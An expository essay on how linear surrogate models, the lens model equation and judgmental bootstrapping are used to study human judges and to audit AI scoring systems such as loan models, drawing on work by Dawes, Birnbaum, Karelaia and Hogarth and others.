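A linear model can predict people's judgments well even if people don't judge by adding things up. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974 that linear models are bound to fit well when the data contain error and each cue has a monotonic relationship with the predicted variable, meaning that more of the cue always pushes in the same direction. As Slovic and colleagues put it, the linearity may be a characteristic of linear models and not of human judgment.

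Suppose an artificial judge scores each applicant by the weaker of two cues, income and savings, both measured in standard deviations from the average. An applicant with a high income and poor savings is scored on her savings, so a pay rise would not raise her score. If the two cues follow bell curves and correlate at 0.9, the best weighted sum predicts the judge's scores with an R² of 0.98. But it weights income and savings equally, which wrongly implies that a pay rise would raise every applicant's score. If the cues are uncorrelated, the R² falls to 0.73.

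Measurement error makes non-linear judges look even more linear. Dawes considered a rule that accepts a case only when both of two cues clear a threshold, so the boundary between acceptance and rejection has a right-angled corner. When the cues contain measurement error, the best boundary is a curve, which approaches a straight line as the error grows. Noise in the judgments shrinks all the expected weights by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. A conventional scoring program that reads exact figures has neither kind of error, so a good linear fit is slightly better evidence about the program than it would be about a clinician, although the program's cues are probably still monotonic.

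A formula can predict well even when its weights are quite wrong. In another of Dawes's examples, the best formula has four uncorrelated cues with weights of 2, 1, −2 and −1, and someone mistakenly uses 1, 2, −1 and −2. The mistaken formula halves two of the weights and doubles the other two, yet its outputs correlate with those of the best formula at 0.80. Dawes described such problems as having a flat maximum, because predictions get only slightly worse as the weights move away from their best values.

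### The wrong formula can correlate better

Psychologists knew that many formulas would fit, but some hoped to identify the right one by seeing which fitted best. Hillel Einhorn found that a multiplicative formula correlated better than a weighted sum with 32 of 37 people's rankings of hypothetical jobs. When Goldberg made a similar comparison for 29 clinicians, the weighted sum did better every time.

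Birnbaum (1973), in *The Devil Rides Again*, showed that such comparisons can favor the wrong model even when the data contain no error. He invented ratings of neuroticism based on two test scores, the first running from 1 to 8 and the second from 1 to 3. The ratings follow the rule 30 + (first − 6) × (4 − second), so each extra point on the second score raises the rating by 5 when the first score is 1 and lowers it by 2 when the first score is 8. A weighted sum fitted to these ratings adds 1.5 for each point on the second score, whatever the first score is. Yet it correlated with the ratings at 0.930, while the kind of multiplicative formula that Einhorn used reached only 0.899. If the rating is plotted against one score, with a separate line for each value of the other, that formula makes the lines cross where the test scores equal zero, which doesn't match the true rule.

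In Birnbaum's second example, the correct model was additive. Both cues took the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and each doubling of either cue added one point to the rating. The multiplicative formula correlated with the ratings at 0.998 and the weighted sum at only 0.933, because a weighted sum is linear in each cue and the cues had curved effects. A researcher who chose between the models by correlation would have picked the wrong one in both examples.

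The same happens with real data. In *Note on functional measurement and data analysis*, Anderson (1977) fitted an additive model to each of five experiments whose results were demonstrably not additive. The correlations between the model's predictions and the results ranged from 0.964 to 0.9997. In one experiment, people judged the average greyness of two chips, and changing one chip had more than twice as much effect at some levels of the other chip as at others, yet the additive model correlated with their judgments at 0.983. Anderson and James Shanteau had already found comparable correlations in data where a cue raised the judgment in some cases and lowered it in others. Anderson's explanation was that any plausible model predicts low responses to low stimuli and high responses to high ones, which is enough to guarantee a high correlation.

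These results undercut Hoffman's comparison for the psychologist whose judgments a weighted sum fitted slightly better than a model based on his own description. Such a small gap can't show which model was closer to his thinking. Goldberg's finding that the weighted sum beat every alternative he tested is open to the same doubt, because he didn't test every plausible model. His clinicians had judged personality-test profiles collected by Paul Meehl. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalysed Meehl's data with models that included how widely the scores within each profile were scattered. These models fitted better than the weighted sum, and their departures from linearity made psychological sense.

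Sometimes no case in the sample can distinguish two rules, whatever measure of fit the analyst uses. Suppose an applicant's income counts as +2 and her years in the job as +1. A judge who adds the cues moves from 2 to 3 on learning about the job, while a judge who averages them moves from 2 to 1.5. If every application contains both facts, the average is half the sum, and a regression fits both judges perfectly. The judges' use of the cues differs detectably only when a field is blank. Birnbaum (1976) tested for this difference by training people on each of two cues separately, then asking them for predictions from single cues and from pairs. An averaging model described these predictions better than the adding model that earlier researchers had inferred from large correlations.

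### Two correlated cues

Correlated cues also leave the weights in doubt, because a surrogate with the wrong weights can still predict well. Suppose again that income and savings, measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.9, and that the judge's score equals the applicant's income alone. A surrogate that moves a share d of the weight from income to savings will be off by d × (income − savings) on each score. The variance of income minus savings is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, so the surrogate leaves only 0.2 × d² of the variance in the scores unexplained. If the cues were uncorrelated, it would leave 2 × d² unexplained, ten times as much.

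| Weight on income | Weight on savings | R² if the cues correlate at 0.9 | R² if they don't correlate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.87 | −0.28 |

The third surrogate gives half its weight to a cue that the judge never uses, but still has an R² of 0.95. Its few large errors are on people with high incomes and low savings, or low incomes and high savings.

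The last column also shows that a surrogate with high fidelity on one population can have much lower fidelity on another. Suppose the bank buys a lender with many well-paid young customers who have saved nothing, and income and savings don't correlate among the lender's customers. The third surrogate's R² drops from 0.95 to 0.50 on this population, although neither the judge nor the surrogate has changed.

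With enough accurate data, regression would recover the weights in the first row, since only those fit perfectly. In small samples it may not. A correlation of 0.9 between the cues makes the margin of error on each weight about 2.3 times as wide as with uncorrelated cues. With 50 human judgments and an R² of 0.64, that margin is about 0.4 either way, which covers much of the range in the table. With 5,000 judgments from an AI system, it shrinks to about 0.04.

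However, more data will not help if the auditor has recorded the cues inaccurately. Suppose the system reads each income correctly from a payslip, but errors by the auditor's coder account for a tenth of the variance in her recorded incomes. Savings then carry information about true income that her income column lacks. Regression gives recorded income a weight of 0.67 and savings a weight of 0.33, with an R² of 0.93, no matter how many applications she adds.

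Hoffman knew that regression can give weight to something the judge never saw. In one of his examples, a cue uncorrelated with the judgments gets a weight of −0.566 because it correlates with another cue. He proposed replacing each weight with a relative weight, which is the weight times the cue's correlation with the judgments, divided by R². This reduces the spurious weight in his example to zero. In the payslip example, though, it still attributes 32 percent of the explained variance to savings. Palar and colleagues list highly correlated inputs among the conditions that still cause problems for modern explanation methods.

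### Explanations that must be wrong somewhere

Cynthia Rudin brought the objection into machine learning in 2019, when she argued for using readable models in high-stakes decisions. She wrote that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful to it, because such an explanation would equal the original model and make the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some places. If it disagrees with the black box on a tenth of cases, a user who sees only the explanation can't tell whether a given case is one of them.

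Rudin's example was ProPublica's analysis of the COMPAS risk scores. ProPublica fitted a regression to the scores and found that race still predicted them after adjusting for age, criminal history and other factors. Rudin replied that COMPAS seems to depend on age in a non-linear way. If a regression models that dependence incorrectly, it can attribute some of age's effect to race, because the two are correlated among defendants. A weight on race therefore does not show that COMPAS uses race. Fitting a curve for age, as *Distill-and-Compare* did, solves part of this problem, but an unrecorded cue could have the same effect.

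Rudin's argument is hard to dispute when a surrogate stands in for the system without any account of its errors. It has less force when the auditor publishes the residual for every case, because the residuals show where the surrogate is wrong and by how much. But they don't show that the surrogate gets the other cases right for the right reasons.

In machine learning, the flat maximum and the problem of correlated cues are known as the Rashomon effect, a name the statistician Leo Breiman used in 2001, after the film in which several witnesses give different accounts of one crime. Breiman noted that five predictors can be chosen from 30 in about 140,000 ways, and that many of the resulting regressions will usually have almost the same error but differ on which predictors matter. An auditor who publishes the best-fitting regression has chosen it by a margin that another sample might reverse.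 A party that wants to pass an audit can also make surrogate explanations of its system look acceptable.

### Breaking the correlations

The auditor can remedy this by scoring the surrogate on a factorial grid of incomes and savings, which is easy for her, though it was hard for psychologists. On the grid, the R² of the equal-weights version falls from 0.95 to 0.50, so she can see that something is wrong.

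With a grid, the auditor can also run the test that Birnbaum and Anderson recommended in place of correlations. The auditor plots the scores against income, with a separate line for each level of savings. If the two cues add, the lines are parallel, whatever their shape. For the judge that goes by the weaker cue, each line rises with income until income exceeds savings, then flattens at a different height for each level of savings, so the lines are not parallel. The auditor can then use an analysis of variance to check whether the departures from parallel are larger than noise would produce. The test is sensitive enough that, in an experiment where people chose a rod halfway in length between two others, it detected departures that made up less than a thousandth of the systematic variance.

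With that much sensitivity, an auditor will nearly always find some departure and must decide whether it matters. Anderson suggested that a test is powerful enough when it detects discrepancies that are statistically significant but too small to be important. He applied this to an experiment on how heavy objects feel, where one point out of line made the result significant. He attributed the deviation to an effect at the end of the rating scale and kept the additive model.

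The scale on which the judge answers can also keep the lines from being parallel. In the loan surrogate, a missed payment always lowers the log-odds by 0.60. That lowers one applicant's probability from 50 percent to 35 percent and another's from 95 percent to 91 percent. An auditor would therefore see an interaction between missed payments and the other inputs if she plotted probabilities, but not if she plotted log-odds. Both plots are correct, so she has to say which scale her claim is about.

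Brunswik (1956) maintained that only representative design could show how perception copes with its normal surroundings. Birnbaum took nearly the opposite view, warning that representative samples can exaggerate the fit of a seriously defective model and make it impossible to evaluate. For an audit, each is right about a different claim. The grid shows the form of the judge's rule, and the random sample shows how often the cases that expose a bad surrogate occur among real applicants.

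A simpler check is to change one cue on a real application and resubmit it. If the auditor doubles the applicant's savings on a few dozen applications and the score does not change, then savings have little or no effect in cases like those, whatever weight the regression gave them. The cases also need to differ in their other cues. In Birnbaum's neuroticism data, the second test score has no effect when the first equals 6, so an experimenter who varied the second score only for those patients would wrongly conclude that the judge ignores it.

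An auditor who can't query the system can only report how uncertain the weights are. Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici proposed in 2019 that analysts report the range of a variable's importance over all the models that predict about equally well. In the two-cue example, among all surrogates whose R² is within 0.01 of the best, the weight on savings runs from −0.23 to +0.23, so even its sign is undetermined. But the sum of the two weights stays between 0.90 and 1.10. The auditor can therefore say with some confidence how much income and savings matter together, but not how much savings matter alone. That may be all a regulator needs, unless the law forbids the bank to use one of the two cues.

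### Tracing the process

Another way to study how judges reach their conclusions is process tracing, which means observing them as they decide. Researchers ask people to think aloud, record their eye movements, or put each piece of information in an envelope and note which ones they open. Slovic and colleagues found a fairly consistent pattern in such studies. People facing many options often begin by comparing them on a single attribute and discarding those that fall short, then weigh the advantages and disadvantages of the remaining options. This process is very different from applying one regression equation to every case.

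People's accounts of their own thinking are uncertain evidence, however. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in the 1970s that people are often unaware of what influences their judgments. Slovic and colleagues thought this criticism important but perhaps overstated. Hoffman had asked his judges to divide 100 points among the cues according to their importance. Judge 18's answers agreed well with his regression weights. Judge 15's did not, although a weighted sum completely reproduced his repeatable judgments. Either his answers or the formula described his policy inaccurately, and we can't tell which from the formula's excellent fit.

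Benjamin Kleinmuntz recorded clinicians thinking aloud as they made diagnoses and turned the transcripts into computer programs with branching rules. In *Linear Regression and Process-Tracing Models of Judgment* (1979), he, Einhorn and Don Kleinmuntz argued that such a program and a regression can describe the same process at different levels of detail. A clinician who follows the rule "if this sign is missing, look for that one" is substituting one cue for another, and a weighted sum also lets a high value on one cue make up for a low value on another. On this view, the regression summarises the trade-offs but leaves out the order of the steps, which the program records.

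That defence of regression seems fair for judges that do make trade-offs, but it doesn't cover a judge that decides by whichever cue is weaker, so that no amount of income makes up for poor savings. A regression on correlated cues would still show a trade-off for that judge, and the auditor would need the grid to find out that none exists.

### How much an audit needs to know

Most claims auditors want to make are about a system's behaviour. An auditor can say that a missed payment lowers the scores of a bank's applicants by about 0.60, or that changing the postcode changes the decision, without knowing what happens inside the system. The claim only has to hold for the cases it covers, and she can test that by resubmitting forms. Her report would be the same whichever of Hoffman's two formulas for adding X and Y the system used.

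High fidelity alone justifies using the surrogate only to predict scores for applicants like those in the sample. It doesn't justify reading a single weight as the effect of changing that cue, which has to be measured with an intervention or a grid. It also can't rule out a fault that affects few people, because such a fault barely lowers R². And it is weak evidence of how the system will score applications unlike any the auditor has tried, or how it will behave after its next update. Those predictions depend on how the system works, and for a neural network, at least some of the evidence has to come from inside the network.

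## How accuracy divides between the surrogate and the residual

An auditor can measure a surrogate's fidelity and test its weights without repayment records. With those records, she can also measure how much of the system's accuracy comes from the part of its scores that the surrogate reproduces and how much comes from the residual. If almost none comes from the residual, the residual is noise or error as far as repayment is concerned. If a good deal does, the system is responding to something relevant that the surrogate misses, and it would be a mistake to treat the whole residual as suspect.

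The calculation uses the lens model equation, which Hursch, Hammond and Hursch published in 1964. Ledyard Tucker gave it its present form later that year.

### Deriving the equation

The auditor runs two regressions on the same applications, using the same cues. One predicts the system's score J, and the other predicts the outcome Y, which could be 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who defaulted. Each regression leaves a residual:

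J = s + e

Y = m + u

Here s is the surrogate's prediction of the score, m is the outcome model's prediction of repayment, and e and u are the two residuals. Accuracy means the correlation r between J and Y. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, so the derivation starts from the covariance, which has four parts:

cov(J, Y) = cov(s, m) + cov(s, u) + cov(e, m) + cov(e, u)

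The two middle parts are zero. Ordinary regression always leaves residuals uncorrelated with every cue, because if any correlation remained, changing that cue's weight would reduce the squared residuals further. Both s and m are weighted sums of the same cues, so neither can correlate with e or u. The system's accuracy therefore comes only from the agreement between the two models and the agreement between the two residuals.

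To turn these covariances back into correlations, let Rs be the correlation between J and s. The standard deviation of s is then Rs times that of J, and the standard deviation of e is √(1 − Rs²) times that of J. The same goes for Y, with Re in place of Rs. Dividing through gives the lens model equation:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

| Term | Correlation between | In the loan example |
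|---|---|---|
| r | Judgments and outcomes | How well the scores track repayment |
| Re | Outcomes and the outcome model's predictions | How predictable repayment is from the four cues |
| Rs | Judgments and the surrogate's predictions | How well the surrogate fits (the square root of its R²) |
| G | The two models' predictions | Whether the system combines the cues as repayment does |
| C | The two sets of residuals | Whether the system's departures from the surrogate track repayment |

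The equation is exact when both regressions are least-squares fits to the same cases. It also holds if the auditor lets each cue follow a curve, as long as both models can use the same curves. The two middle parts may not be exactly zero with decision trees or logistic regression, or on cases held back from the fitting, so she should calculate them too.

G can be high even when the weights differ, though it is easy to misread as a measure of their agreement. Suppose the system uses only income, and repayment depends only on savings. If income and savings correlate at 0.9, G is also 0.9, although the system uses the wrong cue. The equation also doesn't reveal whether a system scores every applicant half a point too low, because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation.

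### What the sign of C means

The loan surrogate has an R² of 0.90, so Rs is 0.949. If Re is 0.60 and G is 0.90, the cues contribute 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.949 = 0.512 to the system's accuracy. The residuals contribute C × 0.80 × 0.316, which adds 0.076 if C is 0.30, for an accuracy of 0.588, and subtracts 0.076 if C is −0.30, for an accuracy of 0.436.

A positive C means that applicants who score higher than the surrogate predicts also tend to repay more reliably than the cues predict. Applicant C's guarantor would have this effect if guarantors make repayment more likely. In this example the residual makes up a tenth of the variance in the scores but provides 13 percent of the accuracy, so a surrogate can have high fidelity and still leave out information that helps make the scores accurate. Eshbaugh's surrogates, which matched neural networks closely but predicted outcomes less well, may have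 had this problem.

But a positive C doesn't show that the system's departures from the surrogate are acceptable. If postcodes predict repayment, a system that uses them illegally will have a higher C than one that ignores them.

A negative C is a clearer warning, because it means that the system tends to mark people down when they are better risks than their cues suggest, and that its scores would track repayment better without the residual. This could happen if the system penalised Applicant E's postcode and people there repaid unusually well for their incomes.

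When C is zero, the residual may be pure noise or a repeatable response to something unrelated to repayment. It may also contain helpful and harmful departures that cancel out. The test for missing cues in *Distill-and-Compare* cannot distinguish these possibilities either, because it essentially tests whether C differs from zero, using additive models instead of weighted sums.

### Fifty years of human judges

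Most published values of these terms describe human judges. Karelaia and Hogarth's 2007 working paper collects values from 78 papers, written between 1954 and 2006, that recorded true outcomes as well as judgments. It covers 259 environments, each one a task in a particular experimental setting. On average, an environment had 19 judges who made 88 judgments each. The judgments total almost 320,000. The 2008 journal version covers 249 environments from 86 papers, but the figures here come from the working paper.

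The means were 0.55 for r, 0.81 for G, 0.79 for Re, 0.80 for Rs and 0.05 for C. Putting the last four into the equation gives

0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.613 × 0.600 = 0.512 + 0.018 = 0.530

This falls 0.02 short of the mean accuracy that Karelaia and Hogarth report. The equation is exact for one judge's data, but the average of a product usually differs from the product of the averages. Across environments, G and Rs correlated at 0.42, so judges who combined the cues well also tended to be more predictable. That correlation raises the average of G × Rs from 0.648 to 0.66, which closes about half the gap. The rest is small enough to come from rounding and from studies that didn't report every term.

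On these figures, residuals made up 36 percent of the variance in the judgments but provided only about 3 percent of the judges' accuracy. This is partly because human residuals contain a lot of noise, and partly because residuals can't add much when the cues already predict both the judgments and the outcomes well. With these averages for Re and Rs, even a C of 0.50 would add only 0.18 to r.

### Where residuals carried knowledge

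The residual's share was larger for some groups of judges and tasks. In the table below, the first six columns of figures come from Karelaia and Hogarth, and the last three come from applying the equation to their group means.

| Group | Environments | r | G | Re | Rs | C | From cues | From residuals | Residual's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 200 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.531 | 0.011 | 2% |
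| Some training | 29 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.514 | 0.033 | 6% |
| Experts | 27 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.418 | 0.064 | 13% |
| Cues given | 211 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.525 | 0.011 | 2% |
| Cues found by the judge | 40 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.506 | 0.047 | 8% |

In the last row, the judges had to work out the cues' values for themselves, and often had to decide what the cues were, as an interviewer does with a job candidate. Karelaia and Hogarth take the higher C as a sign that these judges relied on information missing from the researchers' models. A language model that reads a whole loan file is in a similar position, so its C will probably be higher than that of a program that receives a table of numbers.

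Experts had the highest C but were no more accurate than novices (the difference between 0.49 and 0.56 was not statistically significant). Their G was lower, so they did worse with the listed cues, but they partly made up for it through the residual. After Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for C and Re, expertise had no detectable effect on accuracy or G, but experts followed their own policies more consistently.

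The average C for novices partly reflects how the studies were designed. In many laboratory studies, the experimenter creates the outcome by adding random error to a weighted sum of the cues. No judge can predict random error, so C has to be close to zero however skilled the judge is. When such papers gave no value for C, Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero, which is reasonable for those tasks but lowers the average and widens the gap between novices and experts. The laboratory setting probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because C averaged only 0.09 in the 48 field studies, about half the experts' figure.

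Karelaia and Hogarth also worked with averages for each environment, because few papers reported data on individual judges, so they can't say whether a few experts had most of the extra knowledge or every expert had a little. The environments weren't a random sample of tasks, so they treat their significance tests only as rough guides.

Small samples also make regression overstate how much the cues explain. In a quarter of the environments, each judge made about 25 judgments or fewer. With five cues and 25 judgments, a regression on pure noise has an average R² of 0.21. A regression of this size also misattributes about a fifth of any real agreement between the residuals to agreement between the models. With 5,000 judgments from an AI system, that share would be only 0.1 percent.

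### A second meta-analysis

In *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (2013), Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann reported lower accuracy. They excluded studies in which judges received feedback or could learn during the task, arguing that managers and physicians seldom find out how accurate their judgments were. The remaining 31 studies covered 49 tasks, with means of 0.39 for r, 0.63 for G, 0.73 for Re and 0.77 for Rs. Karelaia and Hogarth's 67 environments without learning had similar means of 0.44, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.77, so most of the difference between the two meta-analyses seems to come from the learning tasks.

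Kaufmann and colleagues left C out of their analysis because an earlier review had found that it averaged only 0.08. But combined with their other means, a C of 0.08 implies that about 9 percent of the judges' accuracy comes from the residuals. The share is also 9 percent in Karelaia and Hogarth's environments without learning, where C averaged 0.09. For people who judge without feedback, 9 percent is probably a better estimate than 3 percent.

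The 2013 paper also corrects each term for measurement error and other flaws in the studies. This raises r to 0.45, G to 0.77, Re to 0.81 and Rs to 0.85. But the product of the last three is 0.53, so C would have to be about −0.26 for the equation to hold. This negative value is much more likely to result from correcting the terms separately than from the judges' residuals being that misleading. An auditor dividing up a system's accuracy should calculate every term from the same cases, without these corrections.

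The most useful result for auditors comes from four tasks with 59 experts. Some interpreted lie-detector charts, and the others, mostly psychologists and psychiatrists, predicted violence by prisoners or patients. Before the corrections for measurement error, Re was 0.80 and Rs was 0.85, so the cues predicted the outcomes well and simple formulas predicted the experts well. But G was only 0.17, which means the formulas that predicted the experts poorly matched those that predicted the outcomes, and accuracy was 0.10. In an audit, a fault like this would be in the part of the judgments that the surrogate explains, and an auditor who examined only the residuals would miss it.

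### Extra information or a curve?

A positive C can mean that the judge has information beyond the listed cues, or only that the judgments and the outcomes both follow a curve that the regressions miss. If repayment rates, like the system's scores, stop rising with income at $90,000, both residuals will be negative for very high earners, and C will be positive even if the judge has no extra information.

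In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test that rules out the second explanation. They pair cases with identical cues and swap the two judgments. Any formula based on the cues, however complicated, makes the same prediction for both cases in a pair. If swapping makes the judgments worse more often than chance would, the judge must be using something other than the cues.

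They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, using the nine facts that go into a standard risk score. The judgments were physicians' decisions to admit patients or send them home. The outcome was whether the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or was sent home and had to return to hospital within 30 days. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical facts, swapping the decisions within each pair made them less accurate in 42 pairs and more accurate in 2. If the physicians had used no relevant information beyond the nine facts, the two numbers should have been about equal. Physicians may, for example, have asked about blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

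Yet the physicians' decisions were right only 55 percent of the time. Admitting every patient with a risk score above 1 would have been right 60 percent of the time and caught 98 percent of the patients who needed care, compared with the physicians' 99 percent. A judge can therefore be less accurate than a simple formula and still have knowledge that the formula lacks, which matters when deciding whether to replace the judge with a model.

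A conventional scoring program that receives only the listed cues would show no extra information on this test, because it gives the same score to applicants with the same cues. Any positive C must then come from curves and interactions, or from chance. A language model that also reads the free-text box could show extra information, since two applicants with the same four cues may have written different things there.

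### Applying the equation to AI

The derivation does not assume that the judge is human. *Represented but misread* applies the equation to language models that judged whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. For most of the models trained to act as assistants, G was negative. In cross-validation it was −0.58 for Gemma 3 12B and −0.61 for Qwen3, but +0.37 for OLMo 2. Several models took adjectives and long words as signs of AI authorship, but the human messages contained more of both. As with the experts who predicted violence, much of the problem was how the models used readable cues.

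The same paper shows that G can change when a developer trains a model further. On a second task, judging whether hotel reviews were genuine, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant lowered Gemma 3 4B's G from 0.83 to 0.26 and raised Qwen3's from 0.17 to 0.53. An auditor would therefore have to recalculate the terms after each update.

The main obstacle to using the equation is that it requires true outcomes. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so all five terms describe only the applicants it approved. These people differ less from one another than all applicants do, which usually lowers the correlations. Many other AI judgments, such as ratings of essay quality or answer helpfulness, may have no outcome to record.

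Researchers sometimes use another judge as the standard instead. One study in the 2013 meta-analysis compared 13 physicians' ratings of heart failure severity with those of a single physician. Weller and Barkett use the lens model to see whether language models weight cues as organisations do. These comparisons measure agreement, not accuracy. If a human panel stands in for the truth, a positive C could mean that the AI system and the panel share a prejudice that the cues don't capture.

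A low Rs doesn't have to mean that a judge is inconsistent, although Karelaia and Hogarth call Rs "response consistency" and Kaufmann and colleagues describe it as the reliability of a judge's decisions. Rs falls when a judge is noisy, but it also falls when a judge reliably follows a rule that the surrogate can't express. For example, the artificial judge that goes by the weaker of two uncorrelated cues is perfectly consistent, yet its Rs is only 0.85.

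Noise also affects C. Suppose three-fifths of the loan system's residual variance is noise, and C is 0.30 when the auditor submits each application once. If she averages ten submissions of each, C rises to 0.44, although the system has no more information. She can separate the noise from the systematic residual by repeating cases, much as *Latent Coherence* (2026) separates inconsistencies in language models' probability estimates that vary with a question's wording from those that persist across wordings. Until she does, a low C is only weak evidence that the repeatable part of the residual contains nothing useful.

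## When the model of the judge beats the judge

A surrogate always makes the same prediction from the same cues, so it is free of the noise that makes a judge less accurate. An organisation could therefore fit a surrogate to a judge's past judgments and use it in place of the judge. Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping, a name that Robyn Dawes took from the phrase "lifting yourself by your own bootstraps". It requires no record of outcomes, which is its main attraction where outcomes are missing or take years to arrive.

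Suppose a loan officer usually treats a missed payment as seriously as a $15,000 drop in income, but is harsher on some days. A regression on a few hundred of his judgments will estimate roughly his usual penalty, because the harsh and lenient days average out. Applying that penalty to every applicant keeps his policy but removes the effect of his moods. It also removes anything sensible he did outside the formula, such as giving credit for a guarantor. The surrogate will be more accurate than the officer if his moods reduce his accuracy more than his knowledge of guarantors improves it.

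### Clinicians and an admissions committee

Goldberg tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists who had rated 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. For each patient, the psychologists saw 11 scores from a personality test and gave a rating on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Every patient already had a diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could correlate the ratings with the diagnoses. He then fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to each psychologist's ratings and correlated its predictions with the same diagnoses.

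The psychologists' correlations averaged 0.28 and their surrogates' averaged 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 surrogates did better than the psychologist they modeled. This surprised people because clinicians traditionally believed that the diagnosis depended on patterns among the scores, which a weighted sum can't represent. The result held on new cases. When Goldberg fitted the surrogates to 123 profiles and tested them on the other 738, they did better than the psychologists in 79 percent of comparisons. When he fitted them to only 86 profiles, they did better in 72 percent.

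Dawes published a second test in 1971, using graduate admissions at the University of Oregon's psychology department. Armstrong (2001) gives some of the details in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*. Dawes regressed the admissions committee's ratings of 384 applicants on cues such as test scores, undergraduate grades and the quality of the applicant's college. The surrogate's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.78. The committee had admitted nobody whom the surrogate placed in the bottom 55 percent, so in hindsight it could have left those applicants' files unread without changing any admissions.

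The evidence that the surrogate was also more accurate is much weaker. Dawes reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with faculty's later ratings of the students, while the surrogate's predictions correlated at 0.25. Armstrong describes the second correlation as roughly twice the first, which these figures don't support. Dawes could use the committee's ratings for only 23 students, because the rating scale had changed slightly from year to year, and with so few students a gap of 0.06 could easily be due to chance. The comparison also leaves out everyone the committee rejected.

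### Random weights do about as well

Goldberg, Dawes and others first explained these results by proposing that the surrogate extracts the judge's underlying policy from his variable behaviour. If the surrogate is accurate because of that policy, the judge's weights should predict better than random ones. Dawes and Corrigan tested this in 1974 on five datasets. They put all the cues on a common scale and gave each the expected sign, so that better grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour. Then they drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times for each dataset. They also tried equal weights. Dawes calls all such formulas improper linear models, because nobody has chosen the weights to fit the outcomes.

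| What was predicted | Judges | Surrogates of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
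| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not reported |

The figures are correlations with the outcome, averaged over judges or over random formulas. Random weights beat the judges' weights in three of the five tasks, and equal weights beat the judges' weights in all five. So the surrogates' advantage over the judges probably owed little to the particular weights they used. The judges, or the researchers, had identified relevant cues and the direction in which each one pointed. Because of the flat maximum, almost any formula that added those cues up consistently would have done well.

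In a study of Hodgkin's disease that Dawes describes, experts were also better at finding cues than at combining them. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, coded what they saw, and rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did predict survival.

The table also shows when weights are worth estimating from outcomes. Equal weights predicted new cases better than the regression in the grade-prediction tasks, which had 90 students and 10 cues, but the regression did much better with 861 patients and 11 cues. Dawes suggests having at least 15 or 20 cases per cue before trusting regression weights over equal ones.

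If a surrogate predicts repayment well, an auditor should therefore hesitate to attribute its accuracy to the AI system's weights. She can put the same cues on a common scale, weight them equally, and check whether the result predicts repayment just as well.

None of this helps if the judge gets the direction of a cue wrong or relies on irrelevant cues. Armstrong describes a 1917 study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn. A surrogate closely matched their ratings but correlated only weakly with the eventual yield, because the experts gave too much weight to ear length. In a much larger study, 116 interviewers rated the prospects of 26,197 Israeli conscripts. Their ratings correlated at 0.230 with the conscripts' later disciplinary records, and the surrogates' predictions at 0.216. The interviewers had favoured independent-minded conscripts, although Armstrong points out that there was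 no reason to expect independence to keep anyone out of trouble, and the surrogates applied this preference in every case. Some of the language models in *Represented but misread* combined the cues in a way that ran against the truth, and surrogates of those models would be wrong more consistently than the models themselves.

### What the reviews found

Armstrong collected the published comparisons of judges with their surrogates, on subjects as different as student grades, job interviews, stock returns and advertising in *Time* magazine. The surrogates were more accurate in eight of the eleven, less accurate in one (the Israeli conscripts), and tied in two. In four of those eight, however, the researchers tested the surrogates on the same cases they had used to fit them.

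One of those four at first favored the judges over their surrogates. In 1976, Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to say which 30 of 60 firms had gone bankrupt, using five financial ratios. The officers classified 74 percent of the firms correctly and their surrogates 72 percent, and Libby reported that 77 percent of the officers did better than their surrogates. Goldberg noticed that several of the ratios were badly skewed by a few firms with extreme values. He rescaled the ratios, refitted the surrogates to the same judgments, and found that 72 percent of the surrogates now beat their officers. Part of what had looked like knowledge in the officers' residuals was only a nonlinear relationship that Libby's surrogates couldn't fit. Dawes adds that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 percent of the firms correctly.

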